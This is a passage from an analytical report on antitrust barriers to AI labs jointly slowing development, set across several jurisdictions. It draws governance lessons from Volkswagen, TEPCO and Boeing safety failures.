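Some months before its listing, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss safety. He wanted governments to permit these talks but did not think governments had to take part (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Sam Altman agreed that the labs needed to "pace the frontier" and promised independent evaluators the same kind of access to OpenAI that Anthropic had offered. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right.

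Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or new legislation. A day later its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies on public statements and press reports and contains no internal documents. The subscribers treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance. They present the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk. They don't accuse the labs of inventing their safety concerns.

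The subscribers still have to show that the companies agreed to something. Executives can share an opinion about the pace of AI without promising to act on it, and OpenAI's offer to evaluators needn't delay any model. Private talks about release dates would be much stronger evidence of an agreement. No court seems to have ruled on these questions by early December.

The subscribers are asking for a court order against the alleged agreement and three times their losses. If a slowdown cost 50 million subscribers $6 each, a court could award $900 million, more than the $800 million that the two labs in the table gain together by waiting. The threat of such a lawsuit can discourage a useful agreement even if the labs would probably win.

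### Should Congress grant an exemption?

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had proposed an exemption before Amodei's essay. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would let companies share information about serious AI risks, and agree to delay or limit AI development or release if their "exclusive purpose" was to reduce those risks. The risks include help with biological or cyber weapons, loss of human control, and theft by foreign adversaries.

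Under the bill, the companies would have to describe the risk and the planned restriction to the Justice Department in advance, but they would not need its approval, which Japan's old law on recession cartels required. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for safety alone. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase AI risks overall. The public could not see the notices, so outsiders might not know which dangers had led the labs to slow down.

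*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. The sponsors emphasise that it rules out price-fixing and dividing up markets, but the clause prohibiting these refers only to sharing information. The main protection against abuse of agreements to delay a model is the requirement that safety be their exclusive purpose. Google supports the bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations.

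The Trump administration has been hostile to a broad antitrust exemption for AI companies and called their request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

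Most competition experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, also preferred a smaller step. They opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. One warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Another argued that competition authorities have neither the expertise nor the legal power to trade competition against safety. The Chamber, a business group, quotes its experts anonymously and gives no vote count, so the survey is a better guide to their arguments than to how many hold each view.

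New guidance may be coming, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and the FTC are updating their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Felstead adds that the agencies were asked in several submissions to protect joint safety work by AI labs. Meanwhile, labs could share test results through an outside body, as Dean Ball recommends in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

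### Would Europe or Japan be more permissive?

Which competition law applies to an agreement depends mainly on where the agreement affects customers. A German lab with American subscribers could face the same kind of lawsuit as OpenAI, and American labs that sell in Europe have to follow EU law.

| | United States | EU | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can safety justify a restriction? | Uncertain | Yes, under four conditions | Yes, under the same conditions | Sometimes |
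| Advice before an agreement | Justice Department letter or FTC opinion | Informal guidance on new questions | Decision from the Federal Cartel Office | Consultation with the Fair Trade Commission |
| Damages for customers | Three times the loss | The actual loss | The actual loss | The actual loss |

Constantin points out that the EU stopped approving individual agreements in 2004, so it has no waiver to grant. Since then, companies have had to judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions, though the Commission can give informal guidance. In Germany, competitors with a substantial interest in an answer have been entitled since 2021 to a decision from the Federal Cartel Office, normally within six months. A favourable decision would not bind the European Commission or an American court.

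Japanese judges have accepted safety as a legitimate aim but looked closely at how an industry pursued it. In the 1990s an association of toy gun makers limited the power of its members' guns and pressed shops not to stock a stronger one from an outsider. The Tokyo District Court ruled in 1997 that this boycott was illegal, partly because members were breaking the limit themselves. A group of labs that pressed cloud providers to drop an untested rival would face the same objection if its own members skipped the tests.

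### A shared safety test under EU law

In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined how AI companies could cooperate on safety without breaking EU competition law. They found that the risk depended heavily on the agreement's design, and they recommended safeguards and early contact with the authorities.

Suppose several labs hire an independent tester to check whether new models can help someone make a biological weapon. A lab must hold back any model that fails until it passes. Each lab learns only whether a rival's model has failed, and remains free to set prices and release any model that passes.

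An agreement that restricts competition is legal in the EU if it brings real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves enough of it in place. The table compares the shared test with a six-month halt to training any model more powerful than today's best. The Future of Life Institute called for a similar halt in 2023, for systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.

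| Condition | Shared safety test | Six-month halt |
|---|---|---|
| Real benefits | Likely, if the test detects actual dangers | Harder to prove |
| Fair share for consumers | Depends on who would suffer the harm | Less likely, since users also lose safe models |
| Nothing unnecessary | Likely, if the delay ends when the model passes | Unlikely |
| Enough competition | Likely | Doubtful |

The requirement that consumers get a fair share of the benefits could be the biggest obstacle for the shared test. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, benefits to society count only if the people who benefit largely overlap with the customers who bear the cost. In the earlier example, a month's delay prevents $2.5 billion of expected harm. If the model's users would suffer 30% of that harm, the delay saves them $0.75 billion. The agreement then passes if a month without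 the model costs them $0.5 billion but fails if it costs them $1 billion, even though society would gain in both cases.

The Commission was more generous in 1999, when it approved an agreement in which nearly all of Europe's washing machine makers stopped producing their least efficient models. It counted environmental benefits worth more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. Labs could point to this case, since they too would be withdrawing harmful products together, but a washing machine's electricity use is easier to measure than the chance of a biological attack.

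The labs would also have to show that they could not achieve the same safety separately. The payoffs in the earlier table support this, because each lab releases its model if it can't rely on the other to hold back. But if the AI Act already required a developer to hold back a model that failed, the agreement might be unnecessary.

The 2023 guidelines contain an easier route for sustainability standards. The process must be open, nobody may be forced to join, and members must stay free to adopt a stricter standard. Members may share only the sensitive information they need, and companies outside the group must be able to use the standard. If the members' combined market share exceeds 20%, the standard must also not significantly raise prices or reduce quality or choice.

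The leading labs together have far more than 20% of the market, so they would have to show that delays had little effect on users. It is also unclear whether AI safety counts as sustainability. The guidelines define the term broadly enough to include human rights and resilient infrastructure, but they weren't written with dangerous AI models in mind. The Commission could settle this with a guidance letter. It may be reluctant, since the EU's competition chief thinks competition itself reduces AI's risks, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

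### Incumbents and foreign rivals

A shared test could keep small developers out. If testing cost $20 million a model, a lab with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of its revenue to test one model, while a start-up with $100 million would spend 20%. The labs could limit the test to the most capable models or split the cost in proportion to revenue.

The lab with the most capable model would have little reason to join an agreement that required it to pause alone. It will often be the first to fail a test for dangerous capabilities, and its rivals would catch up while it was paused. Alaga and Schuett's scheme avoids this by making the other labs pause similar models, but that also preserves the leader's advantage, much as Japanese quotas favoured the companies that already had the most capacity.

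A foreign lab outside the agreement could take business from everyone inside it, as foreign steel producers could have done in Germany. In the table, waiting together saves each lab $0.5 billion in expected harm and costs it $0.1 billion in sales. If waiting would also lose each lab more than $0.4 billion in sales to an outsider, both would do better to release. An agreement among American labs would therefore work best while Chinese developers are too far behind to win many of their customers. Anthropic has said that a meaningful pause would have to include well-resourced labs in several countries.

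A law that required developers to stop at a certain level of danger would largely remove the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a legal order is not conspiring with its rivals. It could also bind a domestic lab that refused to join a voluntary agreement. But it wouldn't cover foreign labs that don't sell in the country, so governments would still have to agree with one another.

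## Which system has the better safety record in other industries?

Neither system has a clearly better record. Companies in countries such as Germany and Sweden get higher ratings for social responsibility than American and British ones, and in the United States, companies under more pressure from the stock market seem to have more pollution and injuries. But American nuclear plants did not become less safe when their owners had to compete. Disasters don't show which system is safer, because Volkswagen, Tokyo Electric Power and Boeing all failed badly under very different owners and boards.

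### Do companies in coordinated economies behave more responsibly?

*On the Foundations of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Liang and Renneboog, 2016) compares more than 23,000 large companies in 114 countries between 1999 and 2014. It uses 0-to-6 ratings from the financial data company MSCI, which show how well a company manages its environmental and social risks compared with others in its industry worldwide.

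The study grouped countries by legal tradition. Common law leaves managers more freedom and relies on lawsuits to punish misconduct afterwards, while civil law relies more on detailed rules set in advance. Companies in civil-law countries scored about half a grade higher than similar companies in common-law countries, and Scandinavian companies scored highest.

All six of Hall and Soskice's liberal economies have common law and all ten coordinated ones have civil law, but France, Spain and Brazil, which are not among the ten, also have civil law. The result is therefore weak evidence about German boards or Japanese banks in particular. Patient owners don't seem to explain the result, since the ratings had little connection with ownership concentration or the identity of a company's large shareholders. Liang and Renneboog point instead to a lower risk of shareholder lawsuits, stricter rules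 that protect employees and others, and more state involvement in business.

The study also compared how companies responded to disasters elsewhere. After contaminated milk poisoned infants in China in 2008, food companies in civil-law countries raised their product safety scores by about 5 points out of 100 more than those in common-law countries. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, energy companies in civil-law countries improved by about 7 points more on measures such as spill control. Companies in unrelated industries showed no such difference, so a general trend in civil-law countries probably doesn't explain the results.

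But a company can earn good ratings for its policies and reports and still cause great harm. In September 2015 the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices named Volkswagen the world's most sustainable carmaker, about a week before American regulators accused it of cheating on emissions tests.

Another study, *The Legal Origins of Corporate Social Responsibility*, found no difference in environmental performance between the legal traditions. Common-law companies did better on governance and on their work with local communities, while companies under French civil law did better on the treatment of staff. Liang and Renneboog also found that French civil law companies did well on labour relations. The two studies' results match more closely on the treatment of employees than on the treatment of outsiders, who matter more in the case of AI.

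### Does the stock market lead to pollution and injuries?

*Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) uses official American records from 2007 to 2016 to compare listed companies with private ones, adjusting for industry, state, size and debt. Independent private companies emitted about 33% less greenhouse gas than similar listed companies, and the environmental regulator penalised them less often. Companies owned by private equity firms, which usually aim to sell a business at a profit within a few years, polluted about as much as listed ones.

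The private equity result suggests that owners' goals matter more than whether a company is listed, although the sample contained few companies owned by private equity. The main result also depends heavily on the adjustments. Before adjustment, the independent private companies emitted more per dollar of revenue than the listed ones.

Many of the private energy companies were cooperatives, owned by their customers. The gap was even larger for sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which harm people near the power plant, so some of these customers may have been breathing pollution from a company they owned.

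The theoretical paper *Firm Ownership and Pollution* shows why that could matter. Suppose a filter would cost a company $10 million and give each of a million residents a $20 benefit. A resident who owns a millionth of the company would pay $10 and gain $20, so she would vote for the filter. A resident who owns 10% would pay $1 million for the same benefit and vote against it. By this reasoning, many small owners who live with the harm are more likely to prevent it than one patient owner with a large stake. In this respect, a German family company or a Japanese bank group would have little in common with a customer cooperative.

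Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, studied the specific pressure on listed companies to meet analysts' published profit forecasts. Investors can react harshly when a company misses one. Shares in the online marketplace eBay once fell 22% after it missed a quarterly forecast by one cent.

In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel matched American injury records with company accounts. They found that companies that met or only just beat earnings forecasts had an injury rate about 12% higher than other companies. These injuries were associated with heavier workloads and cuts to discretionary spending, including training and supervision. Companies that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries, so a bad year alone doesn't explain the difference.

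The link was weaker in industries with strong unions, as it was in the research on companies that broke their loan conditions. It was also weaker where employers paid more compensation for injuries, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Managers evidently take more care when someone holds them to account for injuries. But few of the people a lab's safety work protects belong to its union or could claim compensation.

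### Why didn't competition make nuclear plants less safe?

Until the late 1990s, every American nuclear reactor belonged to a utility whose regulated prices largely covered its costs. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to companies that had to sell power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

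Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors that were sold with those that weren't, before and after the sales. Emergency shutdowns, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' exposure to radiation all fell at the sold reactors relative to the unsold ones. The sold reactors also produced more electricity.

Hausman suggests that the new owners had more to lose from a shutdown. Suppose a reactor produces 1,000 megawatts, sells its power for $50 a megawatt-hour, and costs $20 a megawatt-hour to run. Each day out of service costs the owner $720,000 in lost profit, or almost $22 million a month. A utility that could recover most of its costs through regulated prices had less reason to worry about shutdowns.

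However, the improvement may not be real. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrected several problems with the data and methods in this research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. Still, competition did not visibly make the plants more dangerous, which counts against the view that market pressure always harms safety.

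International data also count against that view. In *Unbundling the Atom*, Benson (2019) found that American nuclear plants ran much more reliably than those in other rich countries. Reliability isn't the same as safety, but frequent breakdowns are usually a bad sign for safety.

Hausman warns that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and that the explanation depends on a regulator strict enough to close an unsafe plant. Without such a regulator, an owner might keep running a damaged reactor for the same $720,000 a day.

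A lab loses revenue when its service breaks down, but a model that helps a criminal can keep earning money. A regulator could change this by taking unsafe models off the market. In the earlier example, a month's delay costs the lab $1 billion and saves its decision-makers $0.5 billion. Suppose skipping the month's safety work also raises the chance of a suspension by 20 percentage points, and a suspension would cost the lab $3 billion. Waiting then saves another $0.6 billion, so even a lab that cares only about profit would wait.

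The table shows how far each of the four main studies bears on company institutions.

| Study | What it tests | What it doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and Renneboog | A country's legal tradition | Employee directors or bank ties; actual accidents |
| Shive and Forster | A stock market listing | Employee directors or bank ties; private ownership apart from customer ownership |
| Caskey and Ozel | Pressure to meet profit forecasts | Whether patient owners would relieve it; harm to outsiders |
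| Hausman | Competition and market prices | Who sits on the board; catastrophic accidents |

Only Liang and Renneboog included German and Japanese companies. The other studies show what happens when American companies face more or less market pressure, but a German company differs from an American one in many ways besides market pressure.

### Volkswagen

Between 2007 and 2015 Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that could detect an emissions test. The cars cleaned their exhaust properly during the test, but on the road they released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

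Engineers and managers in Volkswagen's engine development knew the company was using software to cheat on emissions tests. According to the facts Volkswagen admitted when it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, some engineers objected in 2006, but a manager told them to continue and not to get caught. Bosch, which supplied the engine software, reportedly warned Volkswagen in 2007 that using it this way would be illegal. Hall and Soskice expect investors to learn such things from suppliers, but Bosch apparently raised its concerns only with Volkswagen.

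Volkswagen's supervisory board could have stopped the emissions cheating if it had known. Employees held ten of its 20 seats, and the state of Lower Saxony, which had 20% of the votes, held two more. The Porsche and Piëch families controlled 50.7% of the votes with 31.5% of the shares. The employees' side had real influence, as it showed in spring 2015 when the chairman, Ferdinand Piëch, tried to remove the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn. The works council and Lower Saxony backed Winterkorn, and Piëch resigned.

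Charles Elson, Craig Ferrere and Nicholas Goossen blame the structure of the board in *The Bug at Volkswagen* (2016). Piëch wanted to build the world's largest carmaker, while the employees and the state wanted jobs, so all of them favoured growth and had little reason to ask how the company achieved it. The paper also argues that employee directors are poorly placed to supervise employees. Shareholders' representatives in German companies often respond by settling matters informally with management, which leaves the full board with too little information.

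Gelter (2016), in *Employee Participation in Corporate Governance and Corporate Social Responsibility*, agrees that employees gained from the cheating while it lasted, but doubts that codetermination caused it. Shareholders gained in the same way, so a board without employees would have faced the same temptation. Gelter thinks how well a company can detect illegal conduct matters more than who elects its directors.

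Other defenders of the German system blame Volkswagen's leaders. *Worker Participation, Sustainability, and the Puzzle of the Volkswagen Emissions Scandal* (Bodie, 2019) criticises a dictatorial management and its cosy relationship with labour leaders, and calls for giving ordinary workers more say at every level. Nils Röper points out in openDemocracy's *Volkswagen's insider system isn't necessarily a bad system* that a 2009 study ranked Volkswagen last for governance among Germany's 30 largest listed companies. Deutsche Bank, which also had many scandals, came first.

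Gelter's argument is the most convincing, partly because American companies have done much the same thing without employee directors. In 1998 seven makers of diesel truck engines, including Caterpillar and Cummins, reached a settlement worth about $1 billion over engines that passed the official emissions test but polluted more on the motorway. But the Volkswagen case counts against codetermination as a safeguard, since employees there had as much formal power as they are ever likely to have at an AI lab.

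The cheating cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion once it became public. Individual managers stood to lose much less. Volkswagen attributed about €300 million of the damage to Rupert Stadler, the former head of its Audi brand, but agreed in 2021 to accept €4.1 million from him, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef* (2026). That is about 1.4% of the damage attributed to him. In October 2026 an appeal court declared the shareholders' approval of the deal invalid, according to ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026).

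Prison is also a distant threat. The last in a series of trials in Braunschweig, against six former managers and employees, opened only in November 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026). Brahmann notes in *VW-Dieselskandal* (2026) that it is still unclear who was responsible.

### Tokyo Electric Power

Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO) falsified inspection records at its nuclear plants for years. In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, an inspector who had worked there for the American company General Electric, told the Japanese government that TEPCO had hidden damage at its Fukushima Daiichi plant. Officials passed his name to TEPCO. The regulator did not announce until August 2002 that it had found 29 suspected cases of false records at three plants. Many of the cases concerned cracks in reactor parts. TEPCO's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 the company had temporarily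 shut down all 17 of its reactors.

The scandal did not make TEPCO careful enough. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded Fukushima Daiichi, where the main reactor buildings stood 10 metres above sea level. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi site. The executive in charge, Sakae Muto, asked for further research before the company built any defences. A sea wall would have cost tens of billions of yen and taken about four years, so it might not have been ready in time. But TEPCO could have made the rooms with the emergency power equipment watertight much sooner. It told the regulator about the 15.7-metre estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

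The regulator could have demanded better defences, but it belonged to the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the accident was man-made and that the government, the regulators and TEPCO had colluded. TEPCO's directors and bankers did little more to check the company. Its board consisted mostly of people who had spent their careers there, and its banks lent it almost 2 trillion yen within weeks of the accident. The state later rescued TEPCO, which spared the banks from writing off their loans.

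Ramseyer offers a simpler explanation in *Why Power Companies Build Nuclear Reactors on Fault Lines*. Because of limited liability, TEPCO knew it would never pay the full cost of a meltdown. Rough figures support this. The stock market valued TEPCO at about 3.5 trillion yen before the accident, and the government later put the cost of the disaster at 23.4 trillion. The shareholders could therefore lose at most about 15% of the total, even less than the 20% private share of harm in the delay rule. The executives did not have to pay either. In 2022 a court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO 13 trillion yen, which they could never have done, and a higher court overturned the order in 2025.

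Limited liability and false safety records are also found outside Japan. Also in 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. The plant's operator later paid $28 million and admitted that employees had misled the regulator about earlier inspections.

Tohoku Electric, a Japanese company with much the same institutions, also did far better than TEPCO. Its Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and faced a tsunami of about 13 metres, but it survived because it stood nearly 15 metres above the sea. Yanosuke Hirai, an engineer and former vice-president of the company, had insisted on a high site when the plant was planned in the late 1960s, and Japanese boards and banks didn't prevent the company from listening to him.

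### Boeing

Boeing is a listed American company with no controlling owner and no employee directors. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and the pilots' manual didn't explain it.

Some Boeing staff had seen the danger. According to a 2020 report by a US House of Representatives committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a 2012 simulator test and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. In 2015 an engineer asked whether the failure of one sensor could trigger the software. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, about how the software worked.

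The FAA could have refused to approve the Boeing 737 MAX, but it left much of the checking to Boeing employees. In a 2016 survey, 39% of those employees reported undue pressure. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem, but it let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for safety until after the second crash.

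Boeing had strong commercial reasons not to draw attention to the software. Its European rival Airbus was winning orders with a more efficient version of the A320. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each MAX if pilots needed simulator training to switch to it. The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, but the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits. When shareholders sued the directors for failing to supervise safety, insurers paid the $237.5 million settlement.

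Many critics, including former Boeing engineers, argue that attention to the share price displaced engineering judgement. Boeing bought back about $43 billion of its own shares between 2013 and early 2019, enough to develop a completely new aircraft. Harry Stonecipher, a former chief executive, said in 2004 that he had wanted Boeing "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm".

This plausibly explains why Boeing updated a 1960s design instead of starting again, but it explains the software less convincingly. A second sensor would have cost little, and the pressure to avoid simulator training came from competition for customers. A company with patient owners who cared about market share would have felt that pressure too. Volkswagen's managers had little to fear from the stock market, yet they cheated to sell more cars.

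Muilenburg was also an engineer, so technical knowledge at the top was not enough. Employee directors might have told the board about the pressure on staff, but they would have represented people whose jobs depended on selling the aircraft.

### What can't disasters tell us?

People study these three companies because something went badly wrong. To learn how often each system fails, we would also have to count the companies that faced similar temptations and resisted them, most of which never make the news. A single case can disprove the claim that employee directors always prevent cover-ups, but we can't judge from it whether they make cover-ups less likely.

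Even a complete count of disasters might not show which system is safer. Suppose each system has 50 companies capable of causing a disaster, and a researcher follows them for 20 years. If a company's chance of a disaster is 0.2% a year in one system and 0.1% in the other, the researcher should expect two disasters in the first and one in the second. But there is a 39% chance that the safer system will have at least as many disasters as the other.

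The count also depends on what becomes public. Research on company accounts suggests that German and Japanese companies may find it easier to keep bad news among insiders, which would make their record look better than it is. American regulators and courts expose a good deal of misconduct that might stay hidden elsewhere, including Volkswagen's. Industries also differ, so Norway's offshore safety record can't be compared directly with Boeing's.

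### Who speaks for outsiders at an AI lab?

How these companies failed is still relevant to AI. A board can include owners, employees and the state and still have nobody who gains from asking an awkward question. At a lab, the employees may own shares, the suppliers want to sell more computing, and the government may want a national champion. Japan's industry ministry, which promoted nuclear power and supervised its safety before 2011, now pays for much of Noetra's work. If it also judged whether Noetra's models were safe, it would have a similar conflict of interest.

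The people who bore most of the harm had no seat on any of the three boards. Lower Saxony's ministers represented the public at Volkswagen, but their voters gained jobs when the company sold more cars, while the pollution spread far beyond the state. Researchers estimated in 2017 that the excess emissions from the group's cars sold in Germany would cause about 1,200 early deaths in Europe, more than half of them in other countries. A dangerous AI model could harm people over an even wider area.

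Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's foundation are attempts to represent such people, and none of these three companies had a similar body. But such a body can act only on what it knows, and Volkswagen's supervisory board apparently didn't know about the software. A small team at West Virginia University found the excess pollution by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. Outside researchers can't test an unreleased AI model this way unless the lab gives them access or the law requires it to.
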